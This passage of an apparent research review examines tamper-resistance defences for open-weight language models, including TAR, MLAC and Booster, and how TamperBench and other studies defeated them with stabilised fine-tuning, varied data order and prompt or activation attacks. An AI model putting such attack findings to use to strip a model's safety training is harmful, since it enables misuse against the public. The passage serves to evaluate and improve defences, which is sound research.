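Small changes to the training procedure made the attacks on TAR more reliable. Qi and colleagues found that the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps, and they suspect that these caused updates that damaged the model before it could learn. Standard techniques for stabilising training largely removed this obstacle. TAR may therefore have depended partly on making fine-tuning unstable, whereas the Stanford group meant to trap the model in a local optimum. MLAC could have the same weakness. The search in the BERT-tiny experiment varied the learning rate, which would have exposed some forms of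 it, but the group did not report testing other ways to stabilise training.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that the results varied with the order of the data, and found why they had missed this. A data-loading tool had ignored the random seeds they set and used a default one, so the test attacks presented the data only in orders already used to train the defence. After fixing the fault, they ran each attack with three seeds and found that the plateau held for 500 steps in nearly all of them. This answers the criticism for attacks of that length, but not for the 1,000-step attacks that Qi and colleagues ran. The revised results are also still averages.

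*TamperBench* ran a more systematic test, subjecting 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, to nine kinds of tampering attack. For each model and attack, it tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result among those in which the model lost no more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro score. For every model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74.

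TAR did slightly better than the other defences. The worst attack on it scored 0.12 lower than the 0.88 reached by the worst attack on ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. However, the 10% limit applied to each model's own starting score, and TAR started at 18%. A successful attacker would therefore have a much less capable model, but honest users would also have to work with that reduced capability.

The *TamperBench* researchers also trained seven defences themselves, using the settings from the original papers. TAR reduced the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on two other models. Booster's score was within 0.04 of the undefended score on both models for which the paper gives that comparison. These results concern refusals, for which TAR's developers had reported only a modest benefit. *TamperBench* did not include MLAC or test whether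 defences can block knowledge.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports an even worse result for TAR. After an attack, 91.2% of harmful requests succeeded on a model with TAR, compared with 56.0% on the same benchmark for a model with ordinary safety training. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing method and also concerns refusals, so it may understate what TAR can do with careful tuning. But it shows that a meta-learned defence can be worse than none when applied to a new model.

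Some attackers will not fine-tune at all. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that people who run a model themselves can change its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources than training takes. It tests such attacks on three models, one of which has a self-destructive defence. These attacks are not always stronger than fine-tuning, and the only one in *TamperBench* increased harmfulness only slightly in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But there is no obvious reason why a defence that only blocks fine-tuning would stop them.

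The evidence therefore shows that a search over ordinary fine-tuning does not represent real attackers. A good search is still necessary, because even these limited attacks defeated defences that had looked strong.

### The comparison with random weights

Starting from random weights is practical for BERT-tiny, since anyone can train a network with 4.4 million parameters, but not for a large language model. A network with 8 billion random weights would almost certainly still perform at chance after 500 steps of fine-tuning, and bringing it to the level of Llama would mean paying for pretraining.

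Guessing therefore scores about 25% on TAR's questions, which gives the random baseline needed to apply the Stanford measure. On biology, ordinary Llama gives an attacker an advantage of 45.5 points over that baseline. The Stanford definition uses the attacker's best result after the defence. Qi and colleagues exceeded 60%, an advantage of more than 35 points, so TAR removed less than a quarter of the benefit of pretraining. Using the average over 26 attacks instead, which was 35.2%, the advantage is 10.2 points and the defence appears to remove more than three-quarters of the benefit.

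The random baseline can be too strict a standard for a defence to meet. Suppose pretraining costs $1 million and a successful attack costs $200. A defence that raised the cost of the attack to $20,000 would make it 100 times as expensive and would probably deter some people. But it would achieve almost nothing by the Stanford group's compute measure, because the attacker's saving compared with pretraining would fall only from $999,800 to $980,000, or about 2%.

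The baseline can also be too lenient, because an attacker can switch to a similar model that has no block. In *TamperBench*, every undefended model with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached a worst-case harmfulness score of at least 0.86, so an attacker has plenty of alternatives.

Tamirisa and colleagues use the cost of pretraining differently, to decide which attackers to ignore. They assume that no attacker will spend a significant fraction of it, because someone with that much money could instead train a model without safeguards. This is a sensible upper limit on attack spending, but their tests stop far below it. At $200 for 10,000 steps, an attacker with $100,000 could run 5 million steps on a small model.

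Nobody knows how tamper resistance changes with model size. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calculates the compute an attack needs as the compute per step multiplied by the number of steps. The compute per step rises with the number of parameters, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes. Larger models do not seem to be naturally resistant. In preliminary *TamperBench* tests, undefended models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached harmfulness scores of 0.86 and 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, higher than smaller models from the same families. Tamirisa and colleagues list the compute needed to apply TAR to larger models as an unsolved problem. Nobody has tested whether any method can make a large model as hard to misuse as random weights.

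### The value of raising the cost

These defences can be worthwhile even if attackers eventually overcome them. Mitchell and colleagues expected this to happen to some of them. Qi and colleagues, despite their criticisms, accept that such methods may make some attacks harder. They compare a good safety claim to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means that an expert with common burglary tools would need at least 15 minutes to open the safe. The rating is useful to a buyer because it specifies the tools and the time, and a claim about a language model could do the same.

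Meta-learned defences can help against weak attacks. *TamperBench* tested Booster and a version of TAR against an attack limited to 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data. Booster reduced the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These results favour the defences because their settings were tuned against this particular attack. Against a full-strength attack, every defended model still scored at least 0.82.

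A weak attack of this kind resembles an accident, such as a company fine-tuning a model on customer conversations that include a few harmful ones. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues distinguish this safety problem from the security problem of a motivated attacker. A defence that slows harmful learning can improve safety even if it adds little security. The Stanford group's main examples of misuse are security problems.

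Raising the cost of an attack helps less against motivated attackers when they can share their results. A defence that costs $20,000 to break may stop nearly everyone who wants to misuse the model, but only until one person pays and posts the altered weights. Everyone else can then download them for free, as they could with LLaMA after a single user leaked it. The amount of protection therefore depends on how long it takes for someone to pay, and no experiment has measured that yet.
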